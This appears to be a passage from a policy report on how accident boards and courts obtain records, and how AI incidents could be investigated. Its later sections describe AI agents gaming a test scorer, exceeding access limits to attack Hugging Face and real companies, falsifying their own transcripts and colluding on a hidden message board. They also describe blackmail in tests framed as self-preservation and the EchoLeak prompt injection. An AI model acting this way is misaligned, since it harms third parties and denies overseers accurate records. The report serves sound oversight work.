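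The judgments against Poland had more effect. Polish prosecutors reopened their investigation, although the United States again refused to help them. The court also added a rule on highly sensitive documents in September 2023, which would make it harder for a government to argue, as Poland had, that the court could not protect its secrets.

Some Guatemalan military archives turned out to have survived. A witness in a later case told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that he had seen documents from the archive of the disbanded General Staff in 2003 and 2004, and civil war documents in army storage. He did not say these included the papers missing from the Mack case, but his evidence is a reason to distrust an army's claim that its records no longer exist.

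### Researchers with no official mandate

People who are not victims or official investigators have a weaker claim to secret files. Vladimir Šeks, a retired Croatian politician, requested classified presidential records for a book on the founding of the republic. The president declassified 31 of the documents but refused to release the other 25, saying that disclosure might irreparably damage national security and foreign relations.

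In *Šeks v. Croatia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Šeks's request fell under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, because he was seeking existing records to inform the public about a matter of public interest. But the judges unanimously upheld Croatia's refusal to release them. The president had consulted security specialists, and an independent information commissioner and two Croatian courts had then reviewed his decision. At least two of these authorities had read the documents. In the Katyn case, by contrast, no court had independently examined the reasons for secrecy.

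Article 10 therefore gave Šeks a right to a fair review of the refusal, but not to the documents. The court left Croatia wide discretion to decide what threatened its security, and accepted that the authorities could give less detailed reasons than usual because a full explanation might reveal the secret. The commissioner had also noted that Šeks did not explain why his interest in the documents outweighed the danger. That is difficult to explain without having read them, although a researcher could at least say which historical question each document might settle.

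Unlike a victim's family, an outside researcher usually cannot rely on the state's duty to investigate. The right Šeks used covers only state-held information, so it would not help a researcher seeking a private company's records.

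## How do accident investigation boards get records from companies and public bodies?

Accident investigation boards get records mainly because a statute lets them demand evidence from private companies as well as public bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and many others on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It looks for causes and does not decide who should pay damages or go to prison. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They vote on the probable cause of major accidents, according to NTSB guidance (2024).

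### The NTSB's powers

After showing credentials and a written notice, the Board's staff can enter any property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* lets them do anything necessary there to investigate, and lets them inspect any related record or facility during reasonable hours. Its rules on wreckage have much the same effect as a power of seizure, which the law does not mention. People must preserve a crashed civil aircraft and may move it only as the Board's regulations allow. The Board alone decides how to test the parts, who tests them and who may watch, so a manufacturer cannot take its own engine apart first and report what it found.

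In 2024 Congress gave the Board another power, which suits investigations of computerised machines. The Board can now require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorders, the information needed to read them, and the design data needed to simulate the accident independently.

If a company refuses, the Board can issue a subpoena for witnesses or evidence anywhere in the United States. To enforce the subpoena, the Board must ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can treat continued refusal as contempt. After publishing notice of an inquiry, the Board can also order a federal agency to answer questions in writing by a set date.

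The law restricts what the Board may do with trade secrets once it has them. The Board can share them with other agencies, congressional committees and courts under certain conditions. It can also publish them to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to comment.

### Companies and regulators as parties

The Board has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that it manages this partly by letting other organisations join its investigations as "parties". An airline, an engine maker or a pilots' union, for example, supplies people who know the equipment, and they work in groups led by the Board's staff.

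The Board sets the conditions for party status. According to the NTSB, this status is a privilege that confers no rights, and lawyers, insurers and people pursuing claims cannot take part. Parties help to establish the facts, but the Board's staff draft the report. The Board chooses every party except the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. By law, the FAA is a party to every aviation investigation, including those that examine its own conduct.

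The NTSB's party system gives companies a reason to cooperate even without a subpoena, because a party learns early what went wrong with its product and can challenge a mistaken account. But it also lets organisations under investigation help collect the evidence, which was one of the failings in the Jordan case. The NTSB's system is safer because its staff lead each group, and because parties with opposing interests, such as a manufacturer and a union, can check each other's work.

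Bereaved families have no such role. Claimants have objected that dismantling engines and airframes without their experts present can spoil evidence. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, a federal appeals court upheld their exclusion in Graham v. Teledyne (1986) because the Board's function is to find the probable cause, not to determine liability.

### Should investigators protect what people tell them?

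International rules also separate safety investigations from blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets standards for investigating air accidents. Slides from ICAO (2017) quote standard 5.12, under which the investigating state must not release certain records, including cockpit voice and video recordings and their transcripts, for any purpose except accident investigation. Later slides on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, show that the list also covers statements held by the investigating authority.

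Investigation records are protected to encourage people to speak to investigators. A pilot who expects a prosecutor to read the interview may say nothing, and investigators may then miss a mistake that could cause another crash. A designated authority can still release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones.

Restrictions on the use of investigation evidence can harm people who need it for another purpose. Prosecutors could have to do without a pilot's admission to investigators, which may be the clearest account of a crash, and a cockpit recording, which may have no substitute. American families who sue also cannot use the Board's final report as evidence in court, according to slides published by the National Academies. In Europe, the objection to such restrictions has some legal force, since Article 2 requires an investigation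 that can, where appropriate, lead to punishment.

Defenders of the protection can reply that it covers particular records, not the facts. Prosecutors can question the pilot under the ordinary safeguards of criminal law. In the United States, the Board places its factual material in a public docket, except for some proprietary information, and families' lawyers can ask their own experts to interpret it.

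This is a good answer for most civil claims but a weaker one for prosecutions, because a suspect can refuse to repeat to the police what he told investigators. It is also hard to measure how many witnesses speak only because of the protection. The rule is easiest to justify for honest mistakes, which people are more likely to admit if they do not fear punishment. When there is evidence of a deliberate act or a cover-up, the authority deciding on disclosure has much stronger reasons to release the record.

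### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The provision that lets the National Transportation Safety Board test wreckage refers to civil aircraft, but a neighbouring section of the law requires the Board to investigate accidents involving both military and civil aircraft, with the armed forces taking part. The Army and the Federal Aviation Administration became parties to the investigation, along with the airline, several manufacturers and the unions for pilots and controllers.

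Investigators had the most important physical evidence within two days. VOA (2025) reported that they found the airliner's two recorders the day after the crash and the helicopter's the day after that. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the Board's own laboratory recovered about two hours of clear audio from each cockpit. The airliner's data recorder captured about 400 kinds of measurement, but the helicopter's captured only about 70, did not log time or position, and contained invalid pressure altitude readings.

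Investigators learned more by comparing the recordings. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to a different runway. That word is audible on the recordings from the tower and the jet's cockpit, but not on the helicopter's. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the start of the instruction. An investigator with only the tower's recording might have concluded that the crew ignored a clear order.

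By 11 March, the Board had found that a helicopter at its maximum permitted height could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. It urgently recommended closing that section of the route when the runway was in use, and the FAA removed the section from the charts three days later.

Records on the FAA's own systems were harder to get. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the Board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information, even after agreeing to, or had given incomplete answers. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) describes one of these disputes. The FAA's near-miss figures did not match what investigators expected, so the investigators asked for more detail from a database designed to identify collision risks. The FAA's air traffic branch refused, citing concerns about duplicating work. In some cases,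 officials told investigators that their requests were "out of scope".

The investigators noticed the problem with the first near-miss figures they received because they knew roughly what to expect, whereas a less experienced body might have accepted them.

Other records were missing because nobody had made or kept them:

- The FAA had to review its helicopter routes every year, but could not produce any record of having done so for Washington.
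- The Army had no programme for analysing flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew above the permitted height.
- In 2023 the control tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airliners, as happened on the night of the crash.
- The FAA's procedures made it difficult to test controllers for alcohol and drugs in time. The target for an alcohol test is two hours, so a board has to rely on the employer to collect this evidence.

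A subpoena cannot recover a record that never existed. The Board could only recommend that the FAA and the Army start keeping better ones.

Some witnesses were also afraid to talk. One air traffic safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. Annex 13 might not have reassured her, because FAA staff feared retaliation from their managers rather than prosecution. At the Board's public hearing, managers had to sit apart from their subordinates because of concern that their presence was influencing answers. The Board asked every organisation there to confirm it would not retaliate against witnesses. Good Morning America (2025) reported that the Board released thousands of documents in connection with the hearing.

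The Board adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the crash. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) attributes the crash mainly to the FAA, which had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and had not acted on warnings. Controllers had suggested moving the route after a near miss in 2013. FAA data showed that helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 500 feet of airliners 348 times since 2018. The Board also blamed the Army for not making sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The helicopter was at about 278 feet when it hit the jet, on a stretch of the route where the limit was 200 feet.

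The report includes transcripts from both cockpits, so the public can read what a military crew said on its last flight. In the Waycross case, by contrast, the Air Force would not show its accident report even to a judge. The comparison is imperfect because the Washington helicopter was on a pilot's routine annual evaluation flight, not testing secret equipment. Still, despite the FAA's refusals, the Board was able to publish detailed criticism of the agency and the Army within a year, partly because several databases and witnesses pointed to the same danger.

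The Board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to him within 90 days and explain any refusal. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (July 2026), Homendy complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution and that Congress had not passed a final bill.

### The Chemical Safety Board and Transocean

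The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board examines accidental releases of dangerous chemicals from industrial sites. It can issue subpoenas, but it had to fight a long court case over its authority to investigate the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. According to Courthouse News, the board issued five subpoenas for records from Transocean, the rig's owner, including the company's internal investigation.

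Transocean argued that the US Chemical Safety Board had no authority over the Deepwater Horizon accident. 600 Camp's *Was Deepwater Horizon a “stationary source”?* (2014) explains that the board's statute covers releases from a "stationary source", and that the company said this did not include a mobile rig. The statute also bars the board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB is authorised to investigate.

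By July 2013, Transocean had resisted the US Chemical Safety Board's demands for documents for nearly three years. That month an appeals court refused to suspend an order to produce them, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013). In September 2014 the same court ruled for the board by two votes to one. The majority opinion in United States v. Transocean (Reavley, 2014) held that the rig counted as stationary because it was connected to the well and kept a fixed position.

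The board won, but more than four years after the explosion. Its chairman said it needed the documents to establish facts that no other agency had investigated in detail, such as the role of human and organisational failings (Moure-Eraso, 2013, *In Statement, CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso Applauds Appeals Court Ruling*). A company can delay an investigation by disputing the board's authority, without justifying the secrecy of any particular document. Clearer wording in the statute would have given Transocean fewer grounds for such a dispute.

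The board's future has also come into question. In its budget proposal for the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration called for closing it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an advisory committee of officials and private-sector experts within the Department of Homeland Security, set up under a 2021 executive order to review major cyberattacks. It had no subpoena power, so companies could choose whether to answer its questions.

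The board nevertheless produced a severe report on Microsoft in 2024. Hackers based in China had broken into the company's email service the year before and read American officials' messages. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors, as quoted in The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025). Microsoft cooperated with the board. In September 2023, the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. It admitted to the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions.

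The report shows that a voluntary inquiry can uncover embarrassing facts. But Microsoft had good commercial reasons to cooperate, since the American government was a major customer and a victim of the attack. A company that sold little to the government could have refused with less risk to its business, and the board would have had no legal power to compel it.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department's memo said it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* noted that the dismissed members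 could reapply.

A memo was enough to close the board because its members served at the department's discretion. Closing the NTSB would take an Act of Congress, but its individual members are less secure. Trump removed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 during the investigation of the Washington collision, which continued without him.

### Which powers mattered

In the Washington case, the NTSB seems to have benefited more from controlling the physical evidence than from its subpoena power. The recorders went straight to its laboratory, so neither the Army nor the airline could choose what investigators heard. The FAA kept its own databases and could delay or refuse access despite the Board's legal powers. Taking another federal agency to court would have been slow and awkward. The Board could put pressure on the FAA by publicising its refusals, helped by a law that prevents other officials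 from vetting the Board's testimony to Congress.

Subpoenas matter most when a company holds the only copy of a record, as Transocean did with its internal investigation. Even then, they get records quickly only if the statute clearly covers the accident. The Cyber Safety Review Board's experience suggests that legal independence matters as much as the power to demand records, because an investigator who loses the job cannot use records a company has already agreed to share.

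The NTSB's strongest power would be harder to use after an AI incident, because there is no wreckage to take away and transcripts are usually stored on the developer's servers, much as the FAA holds its own databases. Bills for an AI board would therefore need to require developers to preserve such records and let investigators copy them directly, before the developer selects what to hand over.

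## Which records would explain an AI incident?

Investigators who can copy records directly from a developer's servers still have to know which ones they need. Ezell and colleagues offer a starting point for incidents involving AI agents by listing what can make an agent go wrong and matching each cause to the records that would reveal it.

### System, context and cognition

In their framework for AI agent incidents, Ezell and colleagues draw on aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's last error back to the management practices behind it. They look for system causes, contextual causes and cognitive errors.

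System causes lie in how the developer built the agent, so they can affect everyone who uses it. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (instructions the developer adds to each session) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

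Contextual causes are features of a particular use of the agent, such as a vague request, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing false information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles its task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding a fact, choosing a bad plan or carrying out a good one badly. The term "cognitive" refers here to observable mistakes and does not assume that agents think as people do.

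One incident can involve all of these. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email hidden instructions to a user and make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter the message (a system cause), and the inbox contained malicious text (a contextual one). Copilot may also have mistaken the instructions for its user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public accounts do not show which. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, investigators would need the logs, the chain of thought and the documentation of the fix.

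### What each record can settle

An activity log shows what the agent did and in what order. A complete log covers both the model and the software around it, such as filters. Without a complete log, the coroner in the invented hospital case could not tell whether the agent or another program cancelled the heart drug. Investigators also need to know when each action happened. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

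Prompts show what people asked the agent to do. Without them, investigators cannot tell an agent that ignored its instructions from one that followed bad ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 forum post on investigating AI models, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it, which looked like self-preservation. But the prompt had told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and when researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

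The chain of thought suggests why the agent acted, although it can be incomplete or misleading. It is most useful for finding explanations that nobody would otherwise think to test. The same post describes how Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted defamatory stories about its developer among the real results. The model had apparently treated the stories as an attempt to hijack it. An investigator who saw only the false results would be unlikely to guess that explanation.

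Tool and permission settings show what the agent could do and who allowed it. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it open. Someone with only the prompts would have believed the models were offline. In the hospital case, the settings would show whether the agent could cancel an order without a pharmacist's approval, and whether the hospital or the supplier had made that choice.

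System documentation records how the developer meant the agent to work and what the developer recently changed. Without a log of changes, investigators cannot easily tell a new fault from an old one. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused this.

Investigators need the exact model version and its settings to identify the system involved in an incident and run it again. If they test a later version, their results may not apply to the system that was involved.

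Training data can show where a tendency came from. Without it, investigators may establish that an agent behaves badly in certain conditions but not how that behavior arose. Even complete access may not be enough. Anthropic searched its own training data and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the worst of its four incidents.

Staff messages and interviews show who knew about a danger and why they accepted it. Ezell and colleagues do not include them in their list of records to keep. This is a serious gap, because the aviation method they borrowed from covers organisational failings. A cockpit recording, for example, could not have revealed the warnings that the FAA failed to act on before the Washington collision. Staff can also explain the records, as OpenAI's researchers did when Wijk and colleagues asked how the company had assembled its data.

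### Running the model again

A log records what an agent did on one occasion. AI models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can act differently from the same starting point. Investigators need repeated runs to learn how often the agent would have done the same thing and whether changing a condition would have prevented it.

Suppose the hospital transcript shows that the agent read a faulty stock count and then cancelled the order. The coroner's expert restores everything to how it stood just before the cancellation and runs the agent 200 times. The expert then repeats the test twice, changing a different thing each time.

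| Condition | Runs | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Correct stock count | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Faulty count, but an instruction to ask a pharmacist before cancelling | 200 | 0 |

The faulty count made a cancellation much more likely, but the agent kept the order in 176 of the 200 unchanged runs. The two cancellations with a correct count suggest that something else can cause a cancellation. The instruction to ask a pharmacist seems to work, although 200 runs without a cancellation do not prove that the rate is zero. A common rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of runs, puts the upper limit at 1.5% with 95% confidence. At that limit, an agent that met 1,000 faulty counts a year would cancel about 15 orders.

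Small tests can miss a fault. If the true cancellation rate is 12%, the chance of seeing no cancellations in ten runs is 0.88^10, or about 28%. A supplier that ran the agent only ten times could honestly report that it had failed to reproduce the problem.

Anthropic used this method on its own incidents. In one transcript, a model noticed that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original log had made the model look more cautious than it was.

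In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. The model accessed the company's site in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief about its permission therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it knew the company was real, which investigators could not have established from the transcript alone.

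Re-runs have limits. Anthropic's re-runs began partway through a transcript, so the model's earlier misconduct may have encouraged more, and another AI model simulated the outside systems' responses. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, investigators need at least the full message history and saved copies of the agent's files to repeat an incident. Even then, live websites the agent used may have changed.

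### The model's own account

A model's own explanation of why it acted is easy to obtain but is weak evidence. Developers train models to write fluent, plausible text, and a plausible explanation may not describe the process that produced the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, notes that a model may recall a memorised answer and then supply reasons for it.

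A model's answers also depend on how it is questioned. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When researchers then asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told the answers were private, and in 13% otherwise.

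In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as its chain of thought repeatedly stated. The company later decided that those statements did not justify such strong claims. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence after only about one in every 100 actions.

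An agent's denials are especially hard to check. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a limit on testing systems that report whether they can tell two inputs apart. A test can expose a system that claims to see a difference it cannot detect. But a system that sees a difference and denies it can behave exactly like one that cannot see it, so no test of its behaviour can prove that the denial is false. If the hospital agent had said it could not tell that the stock count was wrong, the coroner would have learned very little.

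*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that models' explanations help predict their behaviour on average, and attributes most of the failures to difficulty in putting reasons into words rather than to attempts to hide bias. However, some explanations misled every model that used them to make a prediction, and average reliability helps less when investigating one unusual event. Investigators can still use an explanation as a lead and test it with re-runs.

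Examining a model's internal activity might let investigators avoid relying on what it says, but the tools are immature. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts, recorded how models' behaviour changed, and then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

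### Keeping the records intact

Most of this evidence is useful only if it still exists when someone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic could keep inputs and outputs for up to two years, instead of the usual 30 days, if it detected a breach of its usage policies. The longer period helps with misuse, but an agent that cancels a medicine order by mistake may not breach any policy. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs longer wherever an incident would be more likely or more serious, even before anyone reports one.

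Developers would also have to keep retired model versions and be able to prove which one acted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an action to a particular version, its settings and the information it had at the time. Without it, outside investigators usually have to trust the developer's word that they are testing the right model. A digital fingerprint of the model file, taken soon after the incident, would show whether anyone had later altered the file, but not whether the developer had picked the right one.

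Agents can interfere with the evidence too. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts they examined at OpenAI. The cases they found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had also copied the agents' messages only after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored them, though the researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered those messages. The company itself erased an earlier set of messages in early July, when it switched to a fresh copy of the system while dealing with a flaw that had given agents administrator access.

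Developers can reduce the risk of tampering by immediately copying each log entry to a separate system that the agent cannot reach. But copying does not correct an entry that was false when it was written, so investigators would still need a second source, such as the pharmacy system's timestamps.

Surviving records can also go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth while gathering material for outside investigators, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

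### How much access do outsiders need?

Proposals for outside access usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an outsider can send queries to a model and read its outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current outside evaluations work this way. With white-box access, an outsider can examine the model's internals.

The term "grey-box access" is ambiguous. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of a model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs, prompts and tool records without any internals. An investigator whose agreement promises only "grey-box access" might therefore receive no logs, so an agreement that names each record is safer.

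Deeper access to a model does not always help auditors. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and the auditor's own size, which stood for computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to a model's internals for measuring whether the model treated two groups differently. Some internal access was crucial for detecting lies by four language models, but deeper access was not always better when the lies were of an unfamiliar kind.

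Internal access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. This result is the most relevant to investigators who distrust a record holder, although it comes from small classifiers, not large language models. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors without internal access could negotiate for more queries or computing power instead. That may work for an audit, but the experiments did not cover logs or documentation, and more computing power cannot recover a deleted transcript.

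Developers have reason to be cautious, because even ordinary query access can let outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a US government report, recommends vetting researchers and limiting and monitoring their access. Investigators could also examine confidential material in an isolated "clean room", or rely on a "clean team" whose members can see a company's secrets but take no part in its competitive decisions.

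Such arrangements mainly protect trade secrets. In the hospital case, someone could protect patients by replacing their names with codes and leaving the times, drugs and agent's actions unchanged. If the supplier edits the transcript before the coroner sees it, the coroner has to trust that the supplier removed only the names. If a vetted investigator instead sees the original in a clean room and edits it for publication, the patients keep their privacy and the supplier does not choose the evidence.

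## What access have AI developers given outside investigators?

In July 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, largely on terms it set. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined them under contract. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR broader access for an inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents.

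### The attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the open internet, but from 8 July they got around both restrictions.

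Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

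### What OpenAI agreed to show

The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the researchers about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

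The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

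OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions, which was fair because agents given impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. The other six resembled questions METR had published shortly before. According to The Decoder, METR wanted developers to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to learn how the agents' motives had arisen from their training and use.

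The agreement with OpenAI left out that part of METR's plan. The investigators could not ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

The investigators also could not run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, and it may preserve the model as evidence. But the investigators could not do re-runs like those Anthropic did for its own incidents, so they could not check, for example,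 whether agents with solvable tasks would also have joined the attack.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and the company's staff collected it for them.

### The weeks before the attack

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The company said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software that later hosted the message board. The end date was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

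Those dates suit a reconstruction of the attack, but an inquiry into its causes would have to start earlier. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' habit of leaving notes for one another to training runs in May. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that someone or something had taken control of the software with administrator powers. They took it offline, made fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents set up the message board they used in the attack.

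OpenAI said the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the significance of the message board at the time, and conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. The June alert and the July outage fell within the period the investigators could study, but the agreement kept them from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, and they could not investigate who had approved the restart or what that person knew. The NTSB found the most important failings behind the Washington collision in this kind of history of warnings and decisions.

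OpenAI also disclosed that the main model had trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. The model may therefore have learned in training to look for other agents and ask them for help. The outside investigators were not allowed to test this possibility, which is one of the most important for preventing another attack.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts, several of which embarrass it. It also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser. Wijk and colleagues did not see the technical report before it was published and had no mandate to check it.

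### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August the investigators asked OpenAI for a much broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could state clearly what might be missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying it would need substantial time to reconstruct everything they had asked for.

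During their visit on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete their data was. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

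The gap was unintentional. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that had contributed in other ways. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

The larger set changed the report considerably. The investigators learned from it that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. They could also trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. After the previous visit, they had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They now found that dozens or hundreds of agents had worked on shared projects, and that some had risked failing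 their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The investigators also corrected a more basic mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, for a stage in one of the joint projects, but it was part of an agent's name. That agent had organised much of the cheating and at first sent roughly a fifth of all the assignments on the board. If the investigators had published after two days, as originally planned, they would probably have missed one of the main organisers.

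OpenAI responded well when the test exposed the gap, but it had been ready to let the inquiry finish with less than a third of the relevant activity. Without the sample, nobody outside the company could have known how much was missing.

### What a sample of 100 messages can establish

The investigators repeated the test on their final set of about 1,300 transcripts. They drew 100 messages from the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board and had an AI agent search for the source of each one. For 93, it found the exact action that produced the message. For six more, it found the agent responsible but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

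The sample supports a slightly weaker version of the first claim. Suppose that a share *p* of all messages came from agents outside the set. The chance that a random sample of 100 would contain no more than one such message is

(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99.

When *p* is 4.7%, this chance is about 5%. The investigators could therefore be 95% confident that agents outside their set wrote no more than about 4.7% of the messages. The best estimate is 1%, or around 630 messages, but the true number could plausibly be near 3,000. This calculation supports "over 95%", but "well over" depends partly on other evidence. A similar calculation shows that the transcripts probably contain the exact source of between 86% and 97% of the messages.

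This is enough to show that the final set did not have the earlier one's fault. If it had still covered only 30% of the messages, the agent would have had almost no chance of tracing 99 out of 100.

The test is much weaker at showing that no important agent is missing. An agent that sent ten messages had less than a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, yet a single message can matter a great deal. The attack became possible partly because one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. A second sample drawn by agent name would have helped find such gaps, because agents that sent few messages would have been as likely to be picked as those that sent many.

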